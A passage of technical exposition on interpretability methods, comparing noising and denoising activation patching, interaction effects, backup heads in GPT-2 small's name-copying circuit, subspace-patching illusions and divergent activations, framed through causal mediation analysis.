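The balance between the two responses matters for the rock-thrower comparison. By layer 23 of 32, nearly all of the compensation came from the late MLPs. A component that stops suppressing an answer is more like a hand that had been slowing the first rock than like a second rock, so "self-repair" covers more than backups.

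### Four runs of the model

Vaidyanathan and colleagues connect these cases to mediation analysis. For one head, let m₁ be its output on the original sentence and m₀ its output on the ABC sentence. Let r₁ and r₀ be the rest of the residual stream at that layer on the same two sentences, including the outputs of the neighbouring heads. The later layers turn the sum m + r into a score through some function Ψ. Pairing each m with each r takes four runs and gives four scores.

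| Run | Head's output | Everything else | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original sentence | m₁ | r₁ | Ψ(r₁ + m₁) = Y(1, M(1)) |
| Noising | m₀ | r₁ | Ψ(r₁ + m₀) = Y(1, M(0)) |
| Denoising | m₁ | r₀ | Ψ(r₀ + m₁) = Y(0, M(1)) |
| ABC sentence | m₀ | r₀ | Ψ(r₀ + m₀) = Y(0, M(0)) |

The two patching results are differences between rows:

total indirect effect (noising) = Ψ(r₁ + m₁) − Ψ(r₁ + m₀)

pure indirect effect (denoising) = Ψ(r₀ + m₁) − Ψ(r₀ + m₀)

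Both measure the same change in the head, from m₀ to m₁. They differ only in what surrounds the head, and subtracting the second from the first gives the mediated interaction:

interaction = Ψ(r₁ + m₁) − Ψ(r₁ + m₀) − Ψ(r₀ + m₁) + Ψ(r₀ + m₀)

In a transformer, Ψ is nonlinear because it contains softmax functions, normalisation steps and MLPs. If it were linear, moving from m₀ to m₁ would change the score by the same amount whatever the state of the rest of the network, and the interaction would be zero.

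### The curvature bound

Let δM = m₁ − m₀ be the change in the head and δB = r₁ − r₀ the change in everything that bypasses it. Adding δM, δB or both to the ABC run gives the other three runs, so the four runs lie at the corners of a parallelogram. The interaction is the difference between the effects of δM on two opposite sides, one with δB added and one without. Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that its size depends on how much the slope of Ψ changes from one side to the other.

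The *Hessian*, written ∇²Ψ, is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the slope in one direction changes as we move in another. Integrating over the parallelogram gives

interaction = δMᵀ H̄ δB

where H̄ is the average Hessian. It follows that

|interaction| ≤ ‖δM‖ × ‖δB‖ × (the largest value of ‖∇²Ψ‖ on the parallelogram).

So the interaction can't be large if the head barely changes, if everything else barely changes, or if the later layers are almost linear between the four runs.

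In the drug example's equation, Y = 10 + 5T + 2M + 8TM, the 8 corresponds to the Hessian. If the changes in T and M are both half as large, the interaction falls from 8 to 8 × ½ × ½ = 2, while the pure indirect effect falls from 2 to 1. Bringing the two prompts closer therefore shrinks the interaction faster than it shrinks the effects.

The formula sets an upper limit, so prompts that are far apart need not produce a large interaction. As a direct check, Vaidyanathan and colleagues gradually moved the patched outputs of six heads from the original value to the ABC value. The average interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance, as the formula implies if the curvature is fairly constant.

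They also measured interactions in 129 small transformers that a compiler had built from programs. Researchers use such networks to test circuit-finding methods because the correct circuit is known. In 99 of the 129, the interaction was practically zero everywhere. The compiler stores each variable in a separate part of the residual stream, so most effects add. Doing well on these tests therefore doesn't show that a method can handle interactions in a trained model.

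### Heads that change rank

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured all 144 heads in GPT-2 small on the name task, using 1,000 pairs of original and ABC sentences. The table gives average effects on the logit difference, with each head's rank in brackets.

| Head | Group | Pure indirect effect | Interaction | Total indirect effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | 2.575 (1st) | −2.281 | 0.294 (12th) |
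| L9H6 | Name mover | 1.085 (2nd) | −1.558 | −0.473 (142nd) |
| L10H10 | Backup | 0.481 (4th) | −0.368 | 0.113 (20th) |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 (133rd) | 1.236 | 1.214 (1st) |
| L5H5 | Induction | 0.020 (19th) | 1.062 | 1.082 (2nd) |
| L3H0 | Duplicate token | 0.000 (63rd) | 0.544 | 0.544 (5th) |
| L10H7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 (144th) | 0.365 | −1.249 (144th) |

L9H9 copies "Mary" to the output. Inserting its original output into an ABC run raises the logit difference by 2.575, more than for any other head. Replacing that output in an original run (noising) lowers the difference by only 0.294, which is 2.281 less. L9H6 is also one of the three main name movers, yet noising ranks it third from last, which would suggest that the model does better without it.

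L8H6 shows the reverse. It has almost no effect under denoising (−0.021) but ranks first under noising (1.214), and nearly all of that noising effect is interaction. L8H6 helps later heads avoid "John". In an ABC run, the sentence contains neither "John" nor "Mary", so this help makes almost no difference.

L9H9's pure effect may also be large partly because the ABC sentence contains neither name. When L9H9 writes "Mary" in an ABC run, later heads can't attend to that name, so they can do little to copy or suppress it. In the original run they can do both. Removing L9H9 from that run makes some backup heads contribute more and stops L10H7 from suppressing "Mary", so the loss is small.

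A researcher who kept only the top 26 heads would therefore lose important ones with either measure, but different ones in each case. Nine heads in the duplicate token, induction and previous token groups make the top 26 by total effect, but only one of them, L5H5, does by pure effect. The four backup heads that most resemble name movers rank between 4th and 12th by pure effect, but between 15th and 128th by total effect.

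The effects also vary a lot across prompt pairs. For 22 of the circuit's 26 heads, the standard deviation of the pure effect is larger than the average effect. With 1,000 pairs the averages are precise, but they don't describe what happens on a typical sentence.

### AND gates, OR gates and what they leave out

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) had already used logic gates to explain why noising and denoising disagree in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. Suppose components A and B feed into a third. In an AND gate, the behaviour needs both, while in an OR gate either is enough, as with the two rocks. We can compute the effects of A by writing 1 when the behaviour occurs and 0 when it doesn't.

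| Gate | Neither | A only | B only | Both | Pure effect of A (denoising) | Total effect of A (noising) | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| OR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

Noising finds both inputs of an AND gate, and denoising finds both inputs of an OR gate. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore say that noising tests whether a component is necessary and denoising tests whether it is sufficient. They describe backup heads as leaky OR gates because a backup restores only part of what was lost.

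The word "sufficient" can mislead, as another of their examples shows. Suppose a head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron there combines the two words to predict "Prize". Restoring the neuron alone brings back the prediction. But the restored value comes from a run in which the head and both words were intact, so the neuron is sufficient only because that value already includes their effects.

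The gate picture fits the main pattern in the table of heads. L8H6 looks like part of an AND gate and L9H9 like part of an OR gate. To test it further, Vaidyanathan and colleagues noised heads in pairs and measured the *cross-interaction*:

effect of noising A and B together = effect of A + effect of B + cross-interaction

This equals the change in one head's effect when the other is noised. The signs are the reverse of those in the gate table. In an AND gate, noising A removes B's effect, so the cross-interaction is −1. In an OR gate it is +1, because B has an effect only when A is noised.

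All 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head with one of the nine earlier heads had negative cross-interactions, as expected if the later heads depend on the earlier ones. The backup heads matched expectations less well. Three of the four that most resemble name movers had nearly the same effect whether or not the name movers were present, with cross-interactions of at most 0.02 in size. L10H2, which copies both names, behaved more like a real backup, with its effect rising from 0.05 to 0.31 when the name movers were noised. L11H2 went from harming the answer (−0.36) to helping it (0.24).

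This weakens the paper's claim that negative interaction explains why noising overlooks the backups. Those three heads have negative interactions, but they don't replace the name movers in this test. A negative interaction shows only that a head matters less on the original sentence than on the ABC one. Showing that the head is a backup requires a test of the particular heads it might replace.

The negative name movers don't fit the gates either. Without L8H6, the harm done by L10H7 falls by half, from −1.25 to −0.62. L10H7 therefore depends on L8H6, as in an AND gate, but the cross-interaction is positive, as in an OR gate, because L8H6 enables a harmful effect. A positive sign can therefore mean either that one head backs up another or that a harmful head depends on another head.

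### When all the heads do less damage than 26

Interactions also occur between whole groups of heads. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the outputs of the circuit's 26 heads with their ABC values, the logit difference fell by 4.75. When they replaced all 144 heads, it fell by only 3.68. The larger intervention caused a smaller drop on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs, so a few extreme pairs don't explain the result.

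Replacing only the other 118 heads lowered the logit difference by 1.44. The cross-interaction between the two groups is therefore 3.68 − 4.75 − 1.44, or about −2.5. The other heads help when the circuit is intact but push the model towards "John" when it is disabled, so replacing them then raises the logit difference by about 1.1.

The 1.44 is also about three times the shortfall of 0.46 that Wang and colleagues reported when they switched off everything outside the circuit. They replaced the missing heads' activations with averages, whereas Vaidyanathan and colleagues used activations from individual ABC sentences. How complete the circuit appears depends heavily on this choice.

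A second task gave a milder example. Given a phrase such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", GPT-2 small tends to predict an ending above 32. Switching off the MLP in layer 1 lowered the model's score by 0.374, and switching off the MLP in layer 2 lowered it by 0.517. Switching off both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum of the separate drops. Each MLP partly compensates for the loss of the other, so testing them one at a time understates their importance.

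### Does the order of importance survive?

Researchers often use patching to rank components, so Vaidyanathan and colleagues asked how closely the two measures' rankings agree. The table gives the rank correlation between average pure and total indirect effects across all heads in GPT-2 small, where 1 means identical rankings.

| Task | How the prompts in a pair differ | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
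| Subject-verb agreement | Singular or plural subject | 0.996 |
| Name task | The two names swap | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | Gendered word changed | 0.603 |
| Later year | First year changed to end in 01 | 0.513 |
| Name task | All names resampled (ABC) | 0.509 |

The agreement was weaker in some larger models. The correlation fell to 0.15 for the name task with resampled names in GPT-2 medium, and to 0.10 for the later-year task in GPT-2 XL. The leading heads did change places in the name task, but a low correlation across all heads need not mean that they did, because many heads have almost no effect on a given task and their order is close to arbitrary.

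Vaidyanathan and colleagues attribute the pattern to the similarity of the prompts, since the curvature bound is tighter when the prompts are closer. They explain the near absence of interaction in Vig and colleagues' pronoun sentences the same way.

Symmetry may be just as important as similarity. In a singular-plural pair, either sentence could have been the original. If a dataset contains both orders equally often and the outcome is a logit difference, the average pure and total effects must be equal, for the reason given earlier for the arithmetic study. The same holds for swapping two random names. This guarantees a correlation close to 1, however large the interaction is in each pair. The other three tasks have no such symmetry. The gender study also changed only one word per sentence, yet its correlation is 0.603, which suggests that similarity isn't the whole explanation. Comparing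 the average size of the interaction, ignoring its sign, would separate the two explanations.

### Which run is free of interaction?

Vaidyanathan and colleagues describe the pure effect as the part that flows only through the component, and the total effect as that part plus an interaction. Which method measures the pure effect depends on which prompt counts as the treatment, so this description doesn't make denoising the cleaner measurement. Swapping the labels of the two prompts turns each effect into the other with its sign reversed. If the ABC sentence were the treatment and the original the baseline, noising would measure L9H9's pure effect, −0.294, and denoising would measure its total effect, −2.575. Only the interaction, −2.281, would stay the same.

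Denoising measures a head in the surroundings of the ABC sentence, and noising measures it in those of the original, so neither isolates the head. Noising seems more relevant to how the model handles ordinary sentences because it keeps the original surroundings. Denoising is more informative about what L9H9's output can do without later heads compensating for it. When the prompts differ only by a swap of names, neither is the natural baseline.

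Vaidyanathan and colleagues propose reporting the interaction as a warning that a head's effect depends on the prompt, rather than trying to eliminate it. They follow Ikram and VanderWeele, who made the same argument in medicine. Reporting it requires only one more patched run per component, since the two ordinary runs are shared.

### Looking for backups

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend patching in both directions, as does Mueller. That helps with an OR gate, but doesn't show which component stands in for which. Gong and colleagues address this by starting from a known set of main heads. They measure the effect of removing each remaining head, first with the main heads present and then without them, and rank the remaining heads by how much the effect grows.

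Given the three name movers, this method ranked a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94.1% of the time, compared with 66.5% for the best method that used only the intact model. The figure fell to about 40% when the method started from other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, so the result depends on removing the right heads. The test is somewhat circular, because Wang and colleagues had defined the backups by their effect after the same removal. A more independent test removed the name movers and held the selected heads at their normal outputs. This stopped the selected heads from compensating and sharply reduced the logit difference. The method can find a backup only if the researcher already knows what it backs up.

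### Holding Billy's rock still

*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, October 2026) presents a method meant to avoid that requirement. It borrows the idea of a *witness* from the theory of actual causation, which studies what caused a particular event. (This is unrelated to the recanting witness in the medical example.) Suppose we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never touched the bottle. If Suzy doesn't throw, the bottle survives, so her throw counts as a cause again.

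In a network, witnesses are later components that the researcher holds at their normal values while patching an earlier set, so that they can't respond to the patch and compensate for it. Nobody knows in advance which components to hold, so the method averages the effect over many choices of patched sets and witnesses. This average is called a *witness-integrated set effect*.

In GPT-2 small, ordinary noising gave the name movers a group effect of 0.14 and the backups 0.74. With witnesses, the name movers had the larger effect, at 1.16 compared with 0.60 for the backups. The authors regard this as the intuitive result, and it better describes what produces the answer in the undamaged model. But 0.14 is the right figure for predicting what would happen if the name movers were deleted, because a real deletion lets the backups respond.

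Averaging over every possible set is infeasible, so the paper also presents a learning method, JuntaLearner.

1. Each attention head gets an adjustable number that controls how likely the method is to select it.
2. At each step, the method draws several sets of heads, patches each set as a whole on the same pairs of prompts, and measures the effect. It may also hold some later heads fixed as witnesses.
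3. It adjusts the numbers so that sets with large effects become more likely.
4. The sets shrink during training. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, they go from 142 heads to 71, 43, 21 and finally 7. Large sets can catch a main head and its backup together, and small ones help to separate the heads that matter from those that happened to be drawn with them.
5. A ranking of the heads comes from the adjustments recorded along the way.

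The authors tested it on five tasks in GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B, using three scores. *Kill* is the damage done by patching the circuit, as a share of the damage from patching every head. *Faithfulness* is the share of performance that survives when everything except the circuit is patched. *Net* is kill minus the average damage to other tasks, which penalises circuits made of general-purpose heads. Each score is averaged over circuit sizes, with more weight on small circuits.

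| Method | Kill | Faithfulness | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, best settings for each task | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Noising one head at a time | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| MAttr, a rival learning method | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.36 |

With one setting per model, JuntaLearner performs barely better than noising each head separately, the method whose blind spots it is meant to fix. Its advantage is larger in the top row, but the authors chose those settings from dozens of attempts per task using the same scores they report, which inflates the result. Within JuntaLearner, training on shrinking sets did beat training on single heads, so considering sets has some value.

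The practical gain is clearer for large models. Noising every head in Llama-3.1-8B took 97 minutes on the slowest task, while JuntaLearner took 14 to 16 minutes. On the two smaller models, JuntaLearner was two to eight times slower than noising. In a separate public benchmark, JuntaLearner did better than MAttr on kill and net, but MAttr's small circuits were more faithful.

The kill score also inherits a problem from the earlier paper. It counts the effect of patching all the heads as the full effect, but for the name task with ABC sentences, patching 26 heads did more damage than patching all 144, so Wang and colleagues' circuit would score 4.75/3.68, or 1.29. The JuntaLearner paper caps the score at 1 when averaging it, which hides such cases.

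Witnesses were the least reliable part of the method. Holding all the eligible later heads fixed lowered all three scores in GPT-2 and Llama, while in Qwen it raised the net score but lowered the other two. The default settings for all three models use no witnesses, so the results in the table's second row come from patching sets alone.

A likely reason is that fixing later heads blocks useful routes as well as compensation. L8H6 affects the answer by changing where the name movers attend. If the name movers are held fixed, patching L8H6 does almost nothing, because only its direct contribution remains, which is all that path patching to the logits measures. Holding every later head fixed would therefore favour heads near the output and hide those that supply them with information. To block the backups without blocking the rest of the circuit, a researcher has to know which later heads are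 backups.

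## Patching subspaces and values that no input produces

The studies of the name-copying circuit treated each attention head as one mediator. In medicine, a mediator is usually a quantity that already has a name, such as aspirin intake. A network has no predefined variables of this kind, so the researcher has to decide what to treat as a mediator.

In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed interpretability research by the kind of mediator each study used. They consider a mediator good if it lets an explanation use as little of the network as possible, cover a wide range of inputs, account for the behaviour in question and little else, and stay faithful to the original model. These aims can conflict, since treating the whole network as one mediator would cover every input but explain nothing.

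| Mediator | How researchers look for it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| A layer's whole output | Patch each layer in turn | Mixes many kinds of information |
| An attention head or MLP | Patch each one in turn | Can have several roles |
| A neuron | Patch each one in turn | A concept may be spread over many neurons |
| A direction or subspace | Train a search or a probe | There are infinitely many candidates |
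| A sparse autoencoder feature | Train a second network | Needs a separate causal test |

A *direction* is a weighted combination of neurons, and an activation's *projection* on it is a single number. A *subspace* is the set of activations that can be formed by combining one or more directions. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned collection. It can reveal concepts the researcher hadn't thought to look for, but it learns them from patterns in the activations, not from their effects on the output.

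Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) noted in an earlier version of the survey that features people can interpret often don't line up with individual neurons. This is the main reason to patch directions. A researcher can test the 3,072 neurons in each GPT-2 small MLP one by one but can't test every direction, so researchers use optimization to find one that works.

### Checking a network against a simple program

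The best-known search for subspaces to patch comes from work on *causal abstraction*, which asks whether a simple causal model predicts what happens when researchers swap parts of a network's activations. For example, GPT-2 small might complete "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to" by working out whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening sentence, then outputting the name in the other position. This causal model has one intermediate variable, the repeated name's position.

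1. Choose a base sentence, such as the one above, and a source sentence in which the repeated name came first.
2. Set the position in the simple model to "first" while keeping the names from the base sentence. The model now predicts "John".
3. Run the network on the base sentence, but replace the part of the activation that supposedly holds the position with its value from the source sentence. Check whether the network also predicts "John".

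The share of sentence pairs on which the two agree is the *interchange intervention accuracy*. It differs from an indirect effect, which measures how far the output moves. A patch that merely disrupted the network could sharply lower the score for "Mary" without producing "John".

Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed *distributed alignment search* in 2023 to find the part to swap. The method learns a new set of coordinates for the activation, swaps one or more of them, and converts the result back. With a single direction v of length 1, a base activation b and a source activation s, the patched activation is

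b + [(s − b) · v] v.

This changes only the projection on v. The search keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts v so that the network's answers match those of the simple model as often as possible. The researcher then tests v on new pairs.

A search that is too flexible can align a causal model with a network that doesn't implement it. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, cite an argument by Sutter and others that, under certain assumptions, a powerful nonlinear search could align any causal model with a network. Distributed alignment search is more limited because it usually learns a linear change of coordinates, but it can still find a direction that gives the right answers in an unexpected way.

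### A direction that joins two unrelated ones

Suppose a small network copies its input, so that 5 gives 5. The number reaches the output through the residual stream, which goes around an MLP with two neurons. The "copy" neuron equals the input, but the next matrix multiplies it by 0. The "quiet" neuron is 0 for every input, but the matrix would multiply it by 2. The output is therefore

input + 0 × copy + 2 × quiet.

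We now run the network on 1 and patch parts of the MLP with their values from a run on 5. The input in the residual stream stays at 1.

| Patched part | Copy neuron | Quiet neuron | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Copy neuron | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Quiet neuron | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both neurons | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| The direction (1, 1)/√2 | 3 | 2 | 5 |

In the last row, the two runs differ by 4/√2 along the patched direction. Adding this difference to the base activation raises both neurons by 2, and the quiet neuron's increase contributes 4 to the output. The network now behaves as if its input had been 5. Patching this direction therefore has an indirect effect of 4, even though patching the whole MLP has an indirect effect of zero.

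This example is slightly adapted from *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023). The copy neuron is *causally disconnected*, because it varies with the input but can't affect the output. The quiet neuron is *dormant*, because it could affect the output but doesn't vary. The diagonal direction varies with the input through the copy neuron and affects the output through the quiet neuron. Makelov and colleagues call the result an interpretability illusion, since a researcher who saw only the output would think the MLP carried the input.

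They expect such directions to be common. In GPT-2 small, an MLP's second matrix maps 3,072 neuron values to 768 outputs, so at least three quarters of the dimensions in the neurons' activation space are disconnected. These dimensions still pick up much of the information in the residual stream. The same matrix can also write in almost any direction, including directions the MLP doesn't normally use for the task.

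### Name copying and factual recall

Makelov and colleagues looked for a real case by searching for the position signal in the name-copying circuit. The S-inhibition heads write this signal in layers 7 and 8, and the name movers read it from layer 9 onwards. The layer 8 MLP lies between them, but Wang and colleagues had found that it contributed little.

Makelov and colleagues trained one direction in that MLP's neurons and another in the residual stream after layer 8, both at the last token. They tested the directions on pairs of sentences that differed only in the order of the two names, with names and templates they had not used in training the directions. The table shows how much of the logit difference each patch removed and how often it made the model prefer the wrong name.

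| What they patched | Logit difference removed | Predictions reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction found in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

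Patching the whole MLP slightly strengthened the correct answer, while patching one direction inside it removed almost half of the logit difference. Removing the direction's disconnected part eliminated most of that effect, even though this part can't affect the output by itself. The MLP behaved much like the two-neuron example.

The direction in the residual stream passed the same test. For that test, Makelov and colleagues counted a direction as disconnected if it couldn't affect where the three main name movers attended. The trained direction had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction that would shift the name movers' attention most, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching the residual stream because every update at a token position passes through it, so no earlier component's signal can bypass the patch.

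They also ran the search on 40 pairs of facts in GPT-2 XL, training a separate direction for each pair. Patching along such a direction could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but patching the whole MLP or only the connected part of the direction had little effect.

This may help explain why fact editing works in so many layers. Makelov and colleagues proved that every patch along one direction in an MLP has a matching *rank-one edit*, the kind of weight change that ROME makes, with the same effect on the MLP's output at that token. They also found that one-direction interventions closely approximated ROME's edits in layers 20 to 35. Without the disconnected part, these interventions had rewrite scores below 0.001. An edit can therefore succeed through a route that is normally dormant in the model, as the results of Hase and colleagues suggest. This doesn't show that any particular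 layer lacks the fact.

### Is it an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), including developers of the search method, argued in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that these effects are facts about how networks represent information, and that the test for illusions also rejects good explanations.

Wu and colleagues used the original form of the example, in which the copy neuron, the quiet neuron and the number that reaches the output all belong to one layer. That layer holds (1, 0, 1) when the input is 1, and the output weights are (0, 2, 1). Makelov and colleagues had called the third number the correct mediator. But its direction, (0, 0, 1), has a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), whose effects on the output cancel. When Wu and colleagues patched from 5 into 1 using only the remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2), the output was 1.8 instead of 5, so by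 this test the correct direction is also an illusion.

The figure of 1.8 depends on leaving the remainder shorter than length 1. Patching along a direction normally uses a vector of length 1, and rescaling the remainder to that length restores the full output of 5. Wu and colleagues state that rescaling would make the apparent illusion larger, but here rescaling removes it. Their broader objection still holds, because the "illusory" diagonal also gives 5 once its connected part is rescaled to length 1. The layer has only one connected direction, so the test can't distinguish between any two directions.

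The test does work in the two-neuron version, where the third number is outside the MLP and the only connected direction is the quiet neuron, which never varies. The test's result therefore depends on which numbers the researcher groups into one component. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this and defend the usual boundaries by arguing that heads and MLPs tend to do different kinds of work.

The MLP can also be read as producing two opposing effects that cancel. For an input x, the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2 contributes +x to the output, and the direction (1, −1)/√2 contributes −x. Together with the x in the residual stream, the network computes x + x − x. Patching only the diagonal changes one of the two opposing effects, just as a study of the contraceptive pill might change only one of its two effects on thrombosis. However, the two routes in the MLP appear only because the researcher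 chose diagonal coordinates, whereas the pill's two routes are physically separate.

Makelov and colleagues consider the cancelling interpretation unlikely because almost every MLP between two communicating components should contain such a pair of directions, and it would be surprising if all of those MLPs took part in the task. They also found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. This is their best evidence, because an MLP with random weights has learned nothing that the search could have found.

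Wu and colleagues also criticised the experiments. They regard reversing 4.2% of predictions as a failure to find the position signal, since their own studies often reach much higher accuracy, around 85% in one case. They also say that the share of logit difference removed can be misleading. If a patch lowers a name's probability from 50.5% to 50.25%, it removes about half of the logit difference but barely changes the probability.

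The real effect was larger than in that example. The logit difference averaged about 3.5, so the model favoured the correct name by about 33 to 1. Removing 46.7% of that difference would reduce the odds to between 6 and 7 to 1. This is a considerable change for one component, although the model would still usually give the correct name.

When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, they obtained nearly the same accuracies, about 4% in the MLP and 70% in the residual stream. They found that accuracy rose from 11% at the start of layer 8 to 69% at the end, mostly through attention. No single head in that layer was enough, and the two heads that Wang and colleagues had identified there together reached less than 20%. These results support the original account of where the signal appears, but suggest that more heads help carry it.

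Their criticism of the factual recall experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so patching it only had to produce one particular answer. A direction that worked for many unseen facts would be better evidence that the model represents locations along that direction.

Geiger co-authored the later conference version (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024). It still calls the effect an illusion and doesn't discuss the reply in its main text. It adds that the effect seems strongest when the search overfits a small dataset. Overfitting can't fully explain the name-copying result, because that result held for new names and templates.

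Wu and colleagues are right that the effect is real, since the patched run does produce the changed output. But the random-weights result suggests that the effect shows what an MLP in that place could be made to output, rather than what this MLP outputs on an ordinary sentence.

### Activations outside the usual range

After the patch along the MLP direction, the MLP wrote a strong position signal that it rarely writes on unpatched sentences. Interventions on whole activations can also produce unusual values. Causal tracing adds noise, and mean ablation inserts an average that may not resemble any of the activations used to compute it. Even two ordinary activations can form an unusual combination. For example, denoising name mover L9H9 makes its output promote "Mary" in a sentence that doesn't contain that name.

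Grant and colleagues use a circle to show why patching individual neurons tends to produce unusual activations. Suppose the ordinary activations of two neurons fill a circle of radius 1 around the origin. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle because it is 1.41 from the centre. With enough patches, this method produces points outside any shape except a box whose sides are parallel to the neuron axes.

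They then examined three common methods in language models. One adds the difference between two average activations, another replaces activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and the third is a variant of distributed alignment search. All three produced activations that differed more from ordinary activations than two sets of ordinary activations differed from each other.

This *divergence* is often harmless. If a change lies entirely in directions that later layers don't use, it doesn't affect the output. Similarly, if later layers use only the sign of some number, changing it from 3 to 1 makes no difference to the output, even in a context where it is normally about 3 and the combination may be new. Grant and colleagues emphasise that whether divergence matters depends on the claim. A change that doesn't affect the final output may still alter an intermediate layer, which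 would matter to a researcher studying that layer.

### The right answer through the wrong unit

Divergence can mislead even when the output changes as expected. Grant and colleagues constructed a small network that assigns an activation (a, b, c, d) to class A if its score is above zero, and otherwise to class B. The score is the sum of three units, each of which becomes zero if its formula gives a negative number:

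unit 1 = 0.75a + 0.25b + 0.5d − 0.5

unit 2 = b − 0.5

unit 3 = a + b − c − d

Each class has two ordinary activations. The patch adds the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to the class B activations.

| Case | Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, case 1 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, case 2 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
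| B, case 1 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, case 2 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, case 1, patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, case 2, patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both patched activations count as class A, but in case 1 the whole score comes from unit 3, which is zero for every ordinary activation. Grant and colleagues call this a *hidden pathway*, and it can make the patch seem to have found what distinguishes the classes. In case 2 the score comes from unit 1, which the network also uses for real class A inputs, so the hidden pathway explains only half of the result.

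They report that moving the patched activations to the nearest point between the two class A activations removes the effect, and take this as confirmation that divergence caused it. This check is weaker than it seems, because in both cases the nearest point is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the average of the two class A activations, which scores zero. The network wouldn't assign even this average to class A, and no input in the example produces it either.

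A hidden pathway can also have effects that appear only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues extended the network with a third class, C, and a context value that makes C more likely. With ordinary activations, the network chooses C only if the context value exceeds 1.25. After the patch in case 1, a context value of 0.75 is enough. A researcher who tested the patch only at low context values would see the expected answer, A, and miss the change.

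### Keeping patched activations close to ordinary ones

Grant and colleagues propose adding a penalty to distributed alignment search. Suppose a patch should produce an activation that represents "repeated name first". The researcher averages ordinary activations from inputs with that property, and the penalty grows as the patched activation moves away from this average. The search must then find a direction that gives the right answers and keeps activations realistic.

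They tested the penalty on a 7-billion-parameter language model. With a small weight on it, divergence fell without reducing interchange intervention accuracy.

They also tested a version of the penalty that applies only to the directions under study, using artificial activations in ten classes and a small classifier. It reduced divergence along those directions from 0.032 to 0.007, on a standard measure of distance between two sets of points, while accuracy stayed above 99%. When they trained the search on some classes and tested it on others, the penalty improved accuracy. Across these runs, divergence accounted for 73% of the variance in accuracy on the new classes.

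These results are promising, but the evidence for better generalisation comes only from simple artificial data. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty doesn't distinguish harmful from harmless divergence, and that reducing divergence doesn't guarantee the removal of hidden pathways. An average is also a safe target only if the network treats it like the activations that went into it. In their own small network, the average of the class A activations has a score of zero, so a patch that matched it perfectly would fail to produce class A.

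### Setting a variable and having it arise

The medical study relied on *consistency*, the assumption that how a mediator got its value makes no difference to the outcome. This assumption was doubtful because "early return" covered different kinds of recovery.

A network automatically satisfies consistency when a patch replaces a complete activation. If the patch inserts the value that the component would have had anyway, the output stays the same, because later layers receive the same numbers whether an earlier layer computed them or a researcher inserted them.

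The same difficulty arises when researchers label the mediator, because one label can describe many different activations. For example, "the repeated name came first" describes both the activation produced by reversing the names in the sentence and the one produced by patching along a single direction. Reversing the names changes everything in the activation that depends on their order, while the patch changes only one projection. Later layers may treat the two activations differently, as they would if the patch used a dormant route.

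How much this matters depends on the purpose of the patch. Someone who wants to steer a model needs only a reliable effect, so a patch that acts through a dormant pathway may work as well as any other. But a patch can show how the model handles ordinary text only if the patched activation works in the same way as a natural one.

Cho and Sohn couldn't restart the same heart in two ways, but a researcher can run the same network with and without the patch. After patching the position to "first", they can run a real sentence in which the repeated name comes first and check whether the same later heads and neurons respond. Grant and colleagues suggest a check of this kind, which looks for units that are active only after the patch. In their small network, it would identify unit 3.

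## The original assumptions, one by one, inside a network

Patching removes some of the assumptions that Cho and Sohn needed for their study of bystander CPR, makes others irrelevant, and leaves a few as doubtful as before. The table compares their registry with a network in which a researcher replaces one component's whole activation with its value from another prompt.

| Assumption | CPR registry | Patched network |
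|---|---|---|
| Nothing unmeasured affects both the treatment and the mediator or outcome | Doubtful, since nobody recorded the time without blood flow | Holds, because the researcher sets the prompt |
| Nothing unmeasured affects both the mediator and the outcome | Doubtful | Holds, because the researcher sets the activation |
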